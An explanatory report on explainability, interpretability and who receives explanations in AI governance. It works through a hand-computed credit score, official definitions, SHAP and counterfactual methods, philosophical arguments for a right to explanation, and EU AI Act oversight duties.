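# Explainability, interpretability and scope of communication in AI governance

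## What explainability, interpretability and scope of communication mean

Laws, technical standards and ethics frameworks require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and interpretable, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. Explainability is the extent to which people can get an understandable account of how a system reached a result. Interpretability is the extent to which people can follow how the model inside the system turns inputs into outputs. "Scope of communication" is this report's term for a further requirement, which has no settled name in law. It covers who learns about a system, what they are told, and whether they can respond. Transparency is the broader duty to make information about a system available, including explanations.

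Several parties have a stake in these goals. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. The affected person is the person a decision is about. Regulators check that the provider and deployer follow the rules, and the wider public lives with the results. An explanation that suits one party may be useless to another.

### A credit score worked by hand

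Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 450:

score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of euros + 10 × years at address − 50 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, two years at her address and one missed payment scores 300 + 120 + 20 − 50 = 390, and the bank refuses her.

The formula is a model, a rule that turns information about a case into an output. A lender could write the rule by hand, but in machine learning a computer adjusts the rule's numbers (its parameters, here the 4, the 10 and the −50) until the outputs fit past records, such as which borrowers repaid. Income, years at address and missed payments are the model's features. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, and adds that the algorithm does not go back to the object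 itself. So a missed payment enters the formula as a 1 whether the borrower was in hospital or careless.

This model is about as interpretable as a model can be. Anyone can apply it with pencil and paper, which ISO/IEC call simulatability. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt reports that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguishes between understanding a model's whole mechanism, its separate components, and the training algorithm that produced it. Here the whole sum is easy to follow, and each component has a plain meaning, since a missed payment deducts 50 points whoever misses it. But the formula doesn't show why the penalty is 50 and not 20. Mittelstadt adds that people can understand the whole mechanism only for relatively simple models, such as those with few features and few interactions between them.

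People call a model a black box for two different reasons, and ISO/IEC have a separate term for each. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can get only outputs. An opaque box is a system whose workings are unintelligible even to someone who can see all of them, as is usually the case with millions of parameters. The credit score is a closed box to the applicant only until the bank publishes the formula. Publishing the parameters of a large neural network (a model with many layers of simple calculations) would leave it as opaque as before.

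Opaque models are usually explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after the model has given its output. A post-hoc explanation may be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's general operation. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post whose authors write in their own name, presents both as ways to show how each input contributed to a decision. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the responsibility for an output.

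LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies nearest the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The credit score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would in principle return the 4, the 10 and the −50. For a neural network, it returns an approximation that holds only near that case.

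SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could enter the calculation. If the bank's average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has spent five years at one address and has missed 0.4 payments, the average score is 490. The refused applicant scores 100 points less, with 40 points due to her income, 30 to her address and 30 to the missed payment. If the bank instead compares her with someone of average income and average time at one address who has never missed a payment, the missed payment becomes the largest factor, at 50 points. Both accounts are accurate, so the main reason given for the refusal depends on which comparison the bank chooses.

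A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software usually finds one by searching for a small change to the inputs that flips the outcome, although Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that what counts as small is contentious. The applicant is 60 points short. An income of 45,000 euros would have been enough, as would eight years at her address, or three years there and no missed payment. A clean payment record alone would have raised her score only to 440.

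The bank could therefore write to her that she scored 390 against a required 450, and that it would have approved her with an income of 45,000 euros. The letter would be true and easy to understand, but she would not learn from it that her file contains a missed payment.

Neither the letter nor the formula shows whether counting years at an address disadvantages young people or migrants, which a journalist or a tenants' group might want to know. The arithmetic gives reason to suspect that it does. Someone who moved in a year ago gets 10 points, someone with fifteen years' residence gets 150, and the newer resident would need 35,000 euros of extra income to close the gap. Whether this works against a group depends on how often the bank refuses people under thirty or people born abroad, and on whether long residence predicts repayment. The formula contains neither fact, and it does not include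 any reason for scoring applicants at all.

### Official definitions that disagree

Official texts do not use these words consistently, and Mittelstadt writes that broadly agreed definitions do not yet exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines its terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, covers them in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of the AI principles it last updated in May 2024. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, covers them in its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). The definitions from these three bodies, ISO/IEC and Mittelstadt are as follows.

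| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Availability of information about a system and its outputs to those who interact with it ("what happened") | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation ("how") | The meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose ("why") |
| ISO/IEC | Communication of appropriate information to the relevant stakeholders | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Same concept as explainability, except for "intrinsic interpretability", a property of models with an intelligible structure |
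| OECD | Disclosure that AI is in use, understanding of how it works, and public discussion | People affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it | No definition |
| ETSI | Openness to inspection, with no hidden properties | People can account for or understand an action (ETSI prefers "explicability") | No definition of its own |
| Mittelstadt | How people designed, tested and govern the system | Many ways of exchanging information about a model or decision | How a model functions, and how it produced a given output |

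The definitions clash most plainly over which term covers the question "why". NIST assigns it to interpretability, while the technology trade association ITI (2022), following an earlier ISO/IEC definition, assigns it to explainability. The definitions also differ in audience. NIST has operators, overseers and users in mind, while the OECD ties explainability to the people whom an outcome affects. A bank told to make its score "explainable" could reasonably claim to meet NIST's definition by giving the formula to its credit officers, but to meet the OECD's it would still have to explain the outcome to the applicant.

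NIST's usage has also changed. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) treated all these terms as describing how people perceive a system. Transparency meant that an output was sufficient for judging compliance, and interpretability meant that it could support a meaningful decision. The 2023 wording may also change, since the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice of revision. However, the changes it describes, which the White House requested in July 2025, concern misinformation, diversity policy and climate change, not these definitions.

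ISO/IEC avoid the dispute over terms by using "explainability" as an umbrella term, and they acknowledge that some people call the same concept "interpretability". The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records that participants at a British workshop proposed two definitions of explainability when TS 6254 was an early draft. The "policy" definition covered any useful information beyond the result itself, including documentation of the development process and basic training for non-specialists. The "algorithms" definition covered only a system's ability to produce correct reasons for its own behaviour. The published specification has one definition and expressly leaves out transparency and AI literacy, so a bank that teaches its customers about credit scoring is not explaining in ISO/IEC's sense.

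Definitions of transparency also vary. The OECD says that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. ETSI's definition, read literally, allows nothing to be hidden, although ETSI adds that it does not intend to affect intellectual property protections. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a teaching text, treats interpretability as part of transparency, while Mittelstadt treats the two as separate. ISO/IEC's earlier vocabulary standard referred to information "made available" to stakeholders, which TS 6254 changes to "communicated". This small change matters a good deal for scope, because code on a website is available to everyone, but it is doubtful that this communicates it to a refused applicant. In ISO/IEC 12792, which deals only with transparency, ISO/IEC (2025) classify the items of information that different stakeholders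 may need.

Many machine-learning researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability in yet another way. In the online discussion after the workshop, a commenter linked to a paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations. Whether this reduces accuracy is disputed. The commenter called a model interpretable if experts in the subject can fairly easily predict its output for a given input, and used "explainability" only for secondary algorithms that analyse a black box. Adam Leon Smith, who was helping to develop the standard, suspected that the prediction test would not hold in all cases.

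From here on, this report uses the terms much as the commenter does, except that explainability depends on both the method and the person receiving the explanation. Under this usage, the credit score is highly interpretable, but an applicant who is told only "refused" has no explanation. An opaque model can be explainable to some degree, through SHAP or a counterfactual, even though nobody can follow its workings.

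### Who learns what

The two main dimensions of scope of communication are the audience of an account and its object, which may be one decision, the model, or the choice to use the model. For the invented bank, a full set of accounts might look like this.

| | One decision | The model | The choice to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Her score, the data behind it, and what would have changed the result | Which features count, and in which direction | Notice that a score decides, and where to complain |
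| Deployer (the bank) | Grounds for overriding the score in this case | Weights, error rates and known weaknesses | Evidence that the score suits the bank's customers |
| Regulator | A log from which to rerun the case | Formula, training data and refusal rates by group | The bank's assessment of risks and alternatives |
| Public | Normally nothing, because the file is private | A description of the formula with overall results | Reasons for scoring at all and for counting years at address, with a way to object |

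Explanations in ordinary speech sit in the top left corner. In a report that Mittelstadt summarises, the British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute list six kinds of explanation, most of which extend well beyond that corner. Explanations of the rationale and the data used can concern a single decision. Explanations of responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact mostly concern the system or its use.

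An explanation written for one audience usually has to change in content, and sometimes in accuracy, when it is adapted for another. ISO/IEC observe that a developer needs an explanation of the system's inner workings, which an end user may find incomprehensible. For the end user, they suggest identifying the inputs that person can control, and they accept that such an explanation can prioritise comprehension over faithfulness to the inner workings. That may be reasonable when advising someone on their next application, but it is risky when the person suspects a mistake, because the simplification may leave out the detail that was wrong.

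An audience can learn how a system works without being able to respond. The OECD wants affected people to be able to challenge an outcome. In its rationale, it also calls for public discussion among many stakeholders, but with the stated aims of raising general awareness and increasing acceptance and trust. A public meeting with those aims could explain the credit score well and still give residents no way to persuade the bank to drop the address feature.

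### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that the same facts can serve. Justification concerns whether the use of a model as a whole is defensible for everyone who might face it. Recourse is the ability to get a better decision next time by changing one's circumstances. Contestability concerns a decision already made. Huang and Grote define it as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked, and they require only enough evidence to trigger a review. Later cases need a fuller sense of contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, which takes a procedure as well as information.

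The bank's letter about income is a fair start for recourse, but the applicant has to be able to act on the advice. The letter can also mislead her. Suppose she moves to another city for a job that pays 45,000 euros. Her years at address fall to zero and her new score is 300 + 180 + 0 − 50 = 430, so the bank refuses her again. Huang and Grote, drawing on work by Karimi and colleagues, trace this weakness to the assumption that features vary independently, which rarely holds in real life.

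The letter is almost useless for contesting the refusal. If the missed payment is a clerical error and she moved in a year earlier than the file shows, her correct score is 300 + 120 + 30 = 450, which is enough for the loan. But a sentence about income would not prompt her to check either entry. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage refusal and conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask them to confirm the data.

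Huang and Grote also argue that one counterfactual can rarely serve both recourse and contestation. Recourse needs features that a person can change, such as income. A discrimination complaint concerns features that the person cannot easily change and that the decision-maker should not have used, such as race or sex. An applicant might not have got an interview if she were white, or if she were a man, even though a white man with the same record would have got one. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of suspect features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The deployer's interests also differ from those of the person affected. A deployer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose a harmless one, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, cited by Huang and Grote, call explanation hacking.

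Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put several counterfactuals of their own to the model, with a case worker to help them frame the questions. They concede that this costs money and that the number of queries needs a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. They offer the scheme as one example of the support that counterfactuals need, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

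An applicant who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case, whereas justification requires developers and decision-making authorities to show that the model is reliable. Their evidence is its track record, along with audits and validation that lay people could not carry out themselves, and the public is entitled to assurance that experts have done this work. Huang and Grote also include fairness and legitimacy in justification, and for public institutions they add that the rules should rest on principles citizens share. Here, "public justification" means reasons of this sort, addressed to everyone, for using a system at all and for its rules. ISO/IEC use "justification" differently, to mean information sufficient to choose a given decision, without assuming that the information affected the system's actual process. In that sense, the bank could justify a refusal by citing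 a fact that its formula never used.

Evidence about the whole population does not settle the individual case, or vice versa. Even if the bank refused migrants and long-settled residents at the same rate, a migrant might still have a sound complaint of discrimination. A successful complaint would not by itself show that the score disadvantages migrants as a group.

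## Why ethics frameworks, regulators and philosophers ask for explanations

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are a common reference point in Europe. They are voluntary and come from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed in 2018. They start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". Floridi and colleagues introduced the last term in 2018 to capture the need for both transparency and accountability, so it is broader than explainability.

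The group's reasons for the principle changed over time. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, the group started from human dignity, which it took to mean treating people with the respect due to individuals and not merely as data subjects. It reasoned that people with dignity should be free to make choices about their own lives, that free choice requires informed consent, and that informed consent requires some understanding of the system, so AI systems have to be explicable.

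This argument suits a patient deciding whether to let a hospital use a diagnostic tool on her, but it suits the refused loan applicant badly. If every bank in town scores its customers, her consent to scoring means little, and someone who lives on welfare benefits can't opt out at all. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft, and its final text justifies the principle on the grounds that explicability builds users' trust and that people cannot properly contest a decision without information about it. The group also accepted that a black-box model's output cannot always be explained. In those cases it asks for substitutes such as traceability and auditability, and the degree of explicability it asks for depends on how much harm a wrong output would do.

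Both versions cover more than single decisions. Under the draft, groups as well as individuals could request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind AI decisions. Under the final text, the rationale for deploying a system should be available, though the text doesn't specify to whom.

### Five reasons and their audiences

The OECD's principles and the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021 give similar reasons. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute. *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021) dates it to May 2020. The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. The part that gives the reasons, *Benefits and risks*, now carries a notice that it is under review.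 For Singapore, *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) reports a discussion among companies, officials and academics, which is not government policy.

Their reasons fall into five groups, and each calls for an explanation to a different audience.

| Reason | Who relies on it | Who needs the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person | Expert group (draft), OECD, ICO | People who use a system or face its decisions, ideally beforehand |
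| Ability to contest | Expert group, OECD, UNESCO, ICO, Chen | The affected person, after an adverse decision |
| Error detection | ICO, Chen | Developers and deployers |
| Accountability | Expert group, UNESCO, Chen | Regulators, courts and auditors, and for UNESCO also the public |
| Public trust | All five | Users, customers and the public |

The most widely shared reason for asking for explanations is that people need them to contest decisions. UNESCO describes the procedure in the most detail. It wants people to be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. UNESCO connects this to the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and concludes that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which anyone can legally use AI systems. The OECD usefully suggests explaining why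 similar-looking circumstances led to different outcomes. For example, an applicant refused a loan would probably want to know why a neighbour with the same income got one.

To help detect errors, explanations need to reach a different audience from the people affected by decisions, on whom these texts usually focus. Chen describes a loan applicant, Alice, whom a bank refuses without explanation. If the system refused her because of bias learned from its training data, that bias may continue to affect other applicants. But an explanation sent to Alice would rarely expose the bias, since it would cover only her own case. The ICO describes a more plausible mechanism, in which staff who must explain decisions to customers first have to understand the model themselves.

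On accountability, UNESCO and the OECD differ most over source code. The OECD generally exempts it from disclosure, but UNESCO accepts that transparency may require sharing code or datasets where there is a serious threat to human rights. UNESCO also hopes that public scrutiny will reduce corruption and discrimination, which gives outsiders an active role.

Trust is the weakest of the five. Hackston presents it as a condition for getting the economic benefits of AI, and the ICO warns that a public without explanations may be slower to embrace AI, or may reject it. But people who reject a bad system after hearing an accurate account of it have understood the account perfectly well. A deployer that wants acceptance also has a motive to pick whichever explanation reassures. The ICO's own advice comes close to this. Where fairness or physical safety is a central issue and the rationale is hard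 to convey, it suggests showing people how the organisation dealt with those issues, without diving deeply into the rationale. Such an account may be honest, but its recipient has no means of checking it. (Whether explanations raise trust at all is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.)

The ICO also expects that as more organisations explain decisions to individuals, the public will become better informed and take a meaningful part in debates about AI. Individual explanations could make people aware that a computer is scoring them, but they may not give the public knowledge of the system unless someone collects and compares the explanations.

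### Informed self-advocacy

Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, observe that researchers have written far more about how to explain algorithms than about why anyone should. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has developed an influential answer. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A right limits the discretion of decision-makers. A limit of this kind is warranted if it protects a weighty, widespread interest against a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
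2. People subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
3. Opaque algorithms threaten that interest, as do opaque bureaucratic rules.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do, and at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanation, which they hold against the decision-makers.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to have a say in the rules, plan one's conduct to satisfy them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh illustrates its absence with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and finally executed without ever learning the charge or the rules of the process. The second premise avoids the problem with consent in the expert group's draft, because the argument applies precisely where people have no real option of staying away. The argument also covers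 private institutions if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because a critic can reply that people only need evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who was rejected for every low-skill service job he applied for in 2012 and 2013. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Evidence was enough in that case, but only because of the father. Most people who learn that they scored "red" would not know what the test was supposed to measure, or whether it did, so they would not know that there was anything to complain about. To find out, they need the employer's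 reasons for treating the score as relevant.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for something quite different from the bank's letter about income. People should get the relevant rule and the main reasons for it so that they can have a say and correct mistakes. They should also learn what generally brings about the outcome that the rule rewards, so that they can plan. The bank would state that it deducts points for missed payments, explain why it thinks missed payments predict default, and tell applicants what tends to help borrowers repay. It could do this without tracing how the model processed any one file.

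Vredenburgh's best evidence that general rules can be enough comes from Australia, where the government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. The algorithm spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, claiming benefits only in the idle months. The algorithm would record an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she would seem to owe money. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own debt notice.

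But the Australian mistake was in the rule itself. If a bank's rule is sound but the applicant's file wrongly lists a missed payment, telling her the rule helps only if she can also see the file. Vredenburgh might reply that the bank would have to mention the payment to explain why it applied the rule properly. That seems right, though it brings back some of the case-by-case detail that the proposal was meant to avoid.

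### Justification to the public

Huang and Grote draw on Reuben Binns and Seth Lazar for another argument, which starts from the legitimacy of power. Public institutions must exercise their power legitimately, which requires rules that are, in Binns's words, "justifiable by common principles" and do not depend on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. Citizens cannot judge whether an opaque system meets this standard unless the institution states the rules under which it uses the system, so the institution owes them an account of those rules.

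This is a higher standard than Vredenburgh's right sets. Vredenburgh notes that a public justification has to offer sufficient reasons that all citizens should find reasonable, while a rule-based explanation need only give the rule and some information about why it is appropriate. A welfare office that scored claimants partly on how long they had lived at their address could meet the lower standard by publishing the rule and adding that long residence predicts accurate claims. To meet the higher standard, it would have to show that people who have just moved should accept being treated with more suspicion for that reason, and it could not show this with accuracy figures.

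The account also serves a different purpose. People are entitled to it even if they have not lost a benefit and are not planning an application. Huang and Grote report that several philosophers, including Lazar, think informed self-advocacy cannot ground a right to explanation on its own and needs either a complement or a deeper foundation.

### Explanation as communication

Both arguments assume that the institution can give a reasonably true account of its rules. The sociologist Elena Esposito relaxes that assumption in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023). She starts from the way people explain themselves. When someone asks a colleague why she did something, the colleague produces a new statement, fitted to the question, that lets the other person make sense of what happened. She does this without describing her brain activity or even revealing her thoughts. Esposito takes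 from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the view that an explanation succeeds if the recipient "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". Post-hoc methods already let machines produce such statements, so engineers need not give up performance to make a system explainable.

Esposito's test of success is attractive because it includes the recipient's reply, but an explanation can pass it without being accurate. Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation may differ, and usually will, from what the machine used. Vredenburgh requires explanations to be true as well as intelligible, arguing that people who act on false ones will change their behaviour for nothing or fail to hold anyone to account. An applicant who receives a fluent but mistaken explanation about her income can respond, object and elaborate at length without addressing the actual basis for the decision. Esposito's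 conception works better where the recipient can keep asking questions and can check the answers against something other than further answers.

### Objections

One criticism, which Zerilli and colleagues raised in 2019, is that demands for algorithmic explanation impose a double standard. We accept rationalisations from human officials without inspecting their brains, yet we want to see the process that led to an algorithm's conclusions.

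Esposito agrees and would drop the double standard by asking machines only for understandable reasons. Vredenburgh would drop it by requiring explanations from human institutions too. The right applies to any unavoidable institution that relies on informed self-advocacy for its fairness, including a bureaucracy staffed by human clerks. Vredenburgh adds that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because tools for explaining algorithms are available and cheap. This argument has some merit. An auditor can run a bank's model again with one input changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. A faulty model also repeats its mistake on every applicant it assesses, while a prejudiced officer harms only the applicants that officer handles. The objection therefore counts against demands to see every internal step, but much less against a demand for reasons.

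Chen reports a related comparison with medicine, in which doctors prescribed aspirin correctly for a long time without fully understanding how it works. Patients needed to know the dosage and precautions, not the mechanism. The comparison is fair for general use, but lending differs in feedback because a patient finds out whether the headache went away, while a refused borrower can't show that she would have repaid, and the bank doesn't find out either.

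A second criticism is that a right to explanation would burden institutions. According to Huang and Grote, critics including Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, and Karlan and Kugelberg argue that such a right demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provide. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, grant that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but hold that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The OECD shares some of these concerns and mentions possible losses of accuracy and privacy, as well as costs that would fall most heavily on small firms.

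In reply, Vredenburgh narrows the duty to explain. Decision-makers may use a complex model and explain it through simpler, high-level rules. Existing law suggests that this is feasible. US lenders, for example, already have to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. How much an institution must explain also depends on the stakes. If a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, more abstract explanations are enough, provided that all applicants are equally able to use them.

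This answers the objection that explanations are unfeasible better than the objection that they are poorly targeted. A high-level rule may be easy to provide because it leaves out the exception that decided someone's case. Vredenburgh concedes that some systems allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules, and that a simple account can create an illusion of understanding. Companies also cannot be relied on to strike the balance themselves. Chen records the argument that competition and concern for reputation would lead them to explain as much as their users want. But a bank competes for the borrowers it accepts, and loses little by annoying an applicant it has refused.

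Grote and Paulo (2025), as summarised by Huang and Grote, doubt that lay people could use an institution's explanations even if they were good. Interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and most people who face a decision have neither. Regulators have noticed this problem, and the ICO's 2026 draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

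One reply is to give simple explanations, such as counterfactuals. Huang and Grote cite psychological research in which children develop the ability to reason counterfactually about the past between the ages of five and twelve. But a counterfactual can be easy to understand without being useful for contesting a decision, as the applicant's letter showed. Vredenburgh offers a stronger reply, which is to give people free access to experts and advocates, modelled on welfare caseworkers. When a pilot programme in Indiana automated welfare eligibility, claimants received notices reading "failure to cooperate", and a state senator, Vi Simpson, complained that they no longer had a caseworker to call who could tell them which paper or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could, such as a series of qualified applicants failing the same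 personality test.

Having experts interpret explanations for applicants is probably the most practical idea in the debate, and also the one with the least evidence about cost. Vredenburgh argues that the cost stays down because these experts mostly need to know how an institution works, but gives no figures. If an expert has to interpret the explanation anyway, a technical account written for the expert may serve the applicant better than a simple one written for her.

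In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that the need for explanation attaches to a decision and not to the tool that helped to make it. A bank should give reasons for refusing credit whether the refusal came from a neural network, a formula or a clerk, but it need not explain how a neural network sorts its incoming post. A principle that AI as such must be explicable therefore demands too much of harmless uses. The catch is that if we already know which considerations may justify a decision, we could write the rule ourselves and would not need machine learning.

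Robbins is right about harmless uses, and the expert group partly allowed for them by tying explicability to the consequences of error. The catch is less convincing, because a bank may know that income and missed payments are legitimate grounds for refusal without knowing how much each should count, and it can use past records to set the weights. Robbins's argument has more force against models that find their own features in raw data, where nobody has approved the considerations beforehand. It also leaves out questions that apply only to the tool, such as whether the address feature disadvantages migrants.

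### Individuals first, or the public?

Vredenburgh holds that explanations are owed to individuals, even when their content is general, and applies this to rule-making too. Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes the proposal with its reasons and invites comments. Vredenburgh values this because each person who comments needs the reasons to say anything useful. By contrast, Huang and Grote draw from Binns and Lazar the view that an institution must justify its rules even to citizens it will never assess. But they also mention Dishaw, who holds that even the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision.

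Whether individuals or the public come first matters most when an institution has limited money or good reason for secrecy. If individuals come first, a welfare office has done its duty once it has given every refused claimant an explanation she can use, and it may withhold the rest. If the public comes first, the office may have failed even though no claimant has complained, because nobody outside knows what it counts against people. The ICO accepts that an organisation may have to withhold some of the reasoning behind a fraud-detection system from the people being checked, in case they exploit it. An office could follow that advice and still tell the public why it uses an algorithm to check for fraud and how often it accuses innocent people.

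The ethics frameworks mostly put individuals first. They call for public awareness, engagement and trust, but they rarely say that anyone owes reasons to the public as a whole. Two exceptions are the expert group's request for the rationale behind deployment and UNESCO's request that public authorities openly assess whether adopting AI is appropriate.

There is a good case for reversing that order for public bodies. People cannot take their welfare claim to a competitor, and a faulty rule affects everyone subject to it, while each person sees only one result. In the Australian case, publicity about a single method helped many people at once. The public's claim on a private bank is harder to establish, since Huang and Grote apply the demand for shared principles to public institutions. The refused applicant has a stronger claim on the bank, because hers depends on how badly she needs credit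 and how little choice she has about being scored.

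## The EU AI Act: different information for operators, affected people and the public

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and it places stricter duties on systems that pose greater risks. The main duties to explain concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as scoring borrowers, sorting job applications and deciding on public benefits. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it treated a job or benefit applicant unfairly.

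The Act gives each audience different information. Suppose a software company sells the credit score from the first section to the bank, and a computer learned the 4, the 10 and the −50 from past loans. The company is then the provider and the bank is the deployer. If a person had chosen those numbers, the Act would probably not apply, since its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules people wrote. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties to 2 December 2027.

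### What the bank's staff learn

*Article 13*, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

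In Article 13, "interpret" refers to the system's output, so the requirement is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to simulatability. The provider can keep its code, parameters and training data confidential. It could sell the bank a neural network with a SHAP chart beside each score, as long as the staff could understand the chart.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A credit officer who suspects that the missed payment is a clerical error could therefore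 approve the loan anyway, although she could not change the 50-point penalty.

The Omnibus weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they only have to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a given level (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

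### Do people who can follow a model catch its errors?

Articles 13 and 14 are based on the assumption that people who understand a system are better at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with 3,800 participants across four online experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the whole calculation, much like the bank's formula, or only the result. All the models made practically the same predictions.

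People who saw the two-feature calculation were better at working out in advance what the model would predict, so it was easier to understand. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, and seeing the calculation made them worse at correcting large mistakes. For example, the model overpriced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added a large sum for every bathroom, and people who could see this corrected the price less than those who could not. The researchers suspected information overload. In their last experiment, pointing out the apartment's odd features reduced the difference.

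These participants were not property experts and had little at stake. Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy without AI was 73 percent. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the advice alone. Some of those images highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias.

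More recent studies have similar findings. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and concluded that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced staff. At the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override the system. The experiment did not compare transparent models with opaque ones, but it suggests a different weakness in Article 14, that an overseer may notice a problem and still have no reason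 to act on it.

Interpretability can still help people find errors, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error. An auditor who studies the bank's formula for an afternoon can see that it penalises people who have recently moved. But if a credit officer with forty files to clear gets one that wrongly lists a missed payment, the formula will not help her notice, because the error is in the data. A warning that the case is unusual, or an instruction to confirm missed payments with the applicant, would probably help her more. Article 14 allows such measures, and providers would benefit from testing them with actual staff before relying on a description of the model.

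### What the refused applicant can obtain

Deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, but only Article 86 entitles those people to an explanation of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had called for such a right, according to its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

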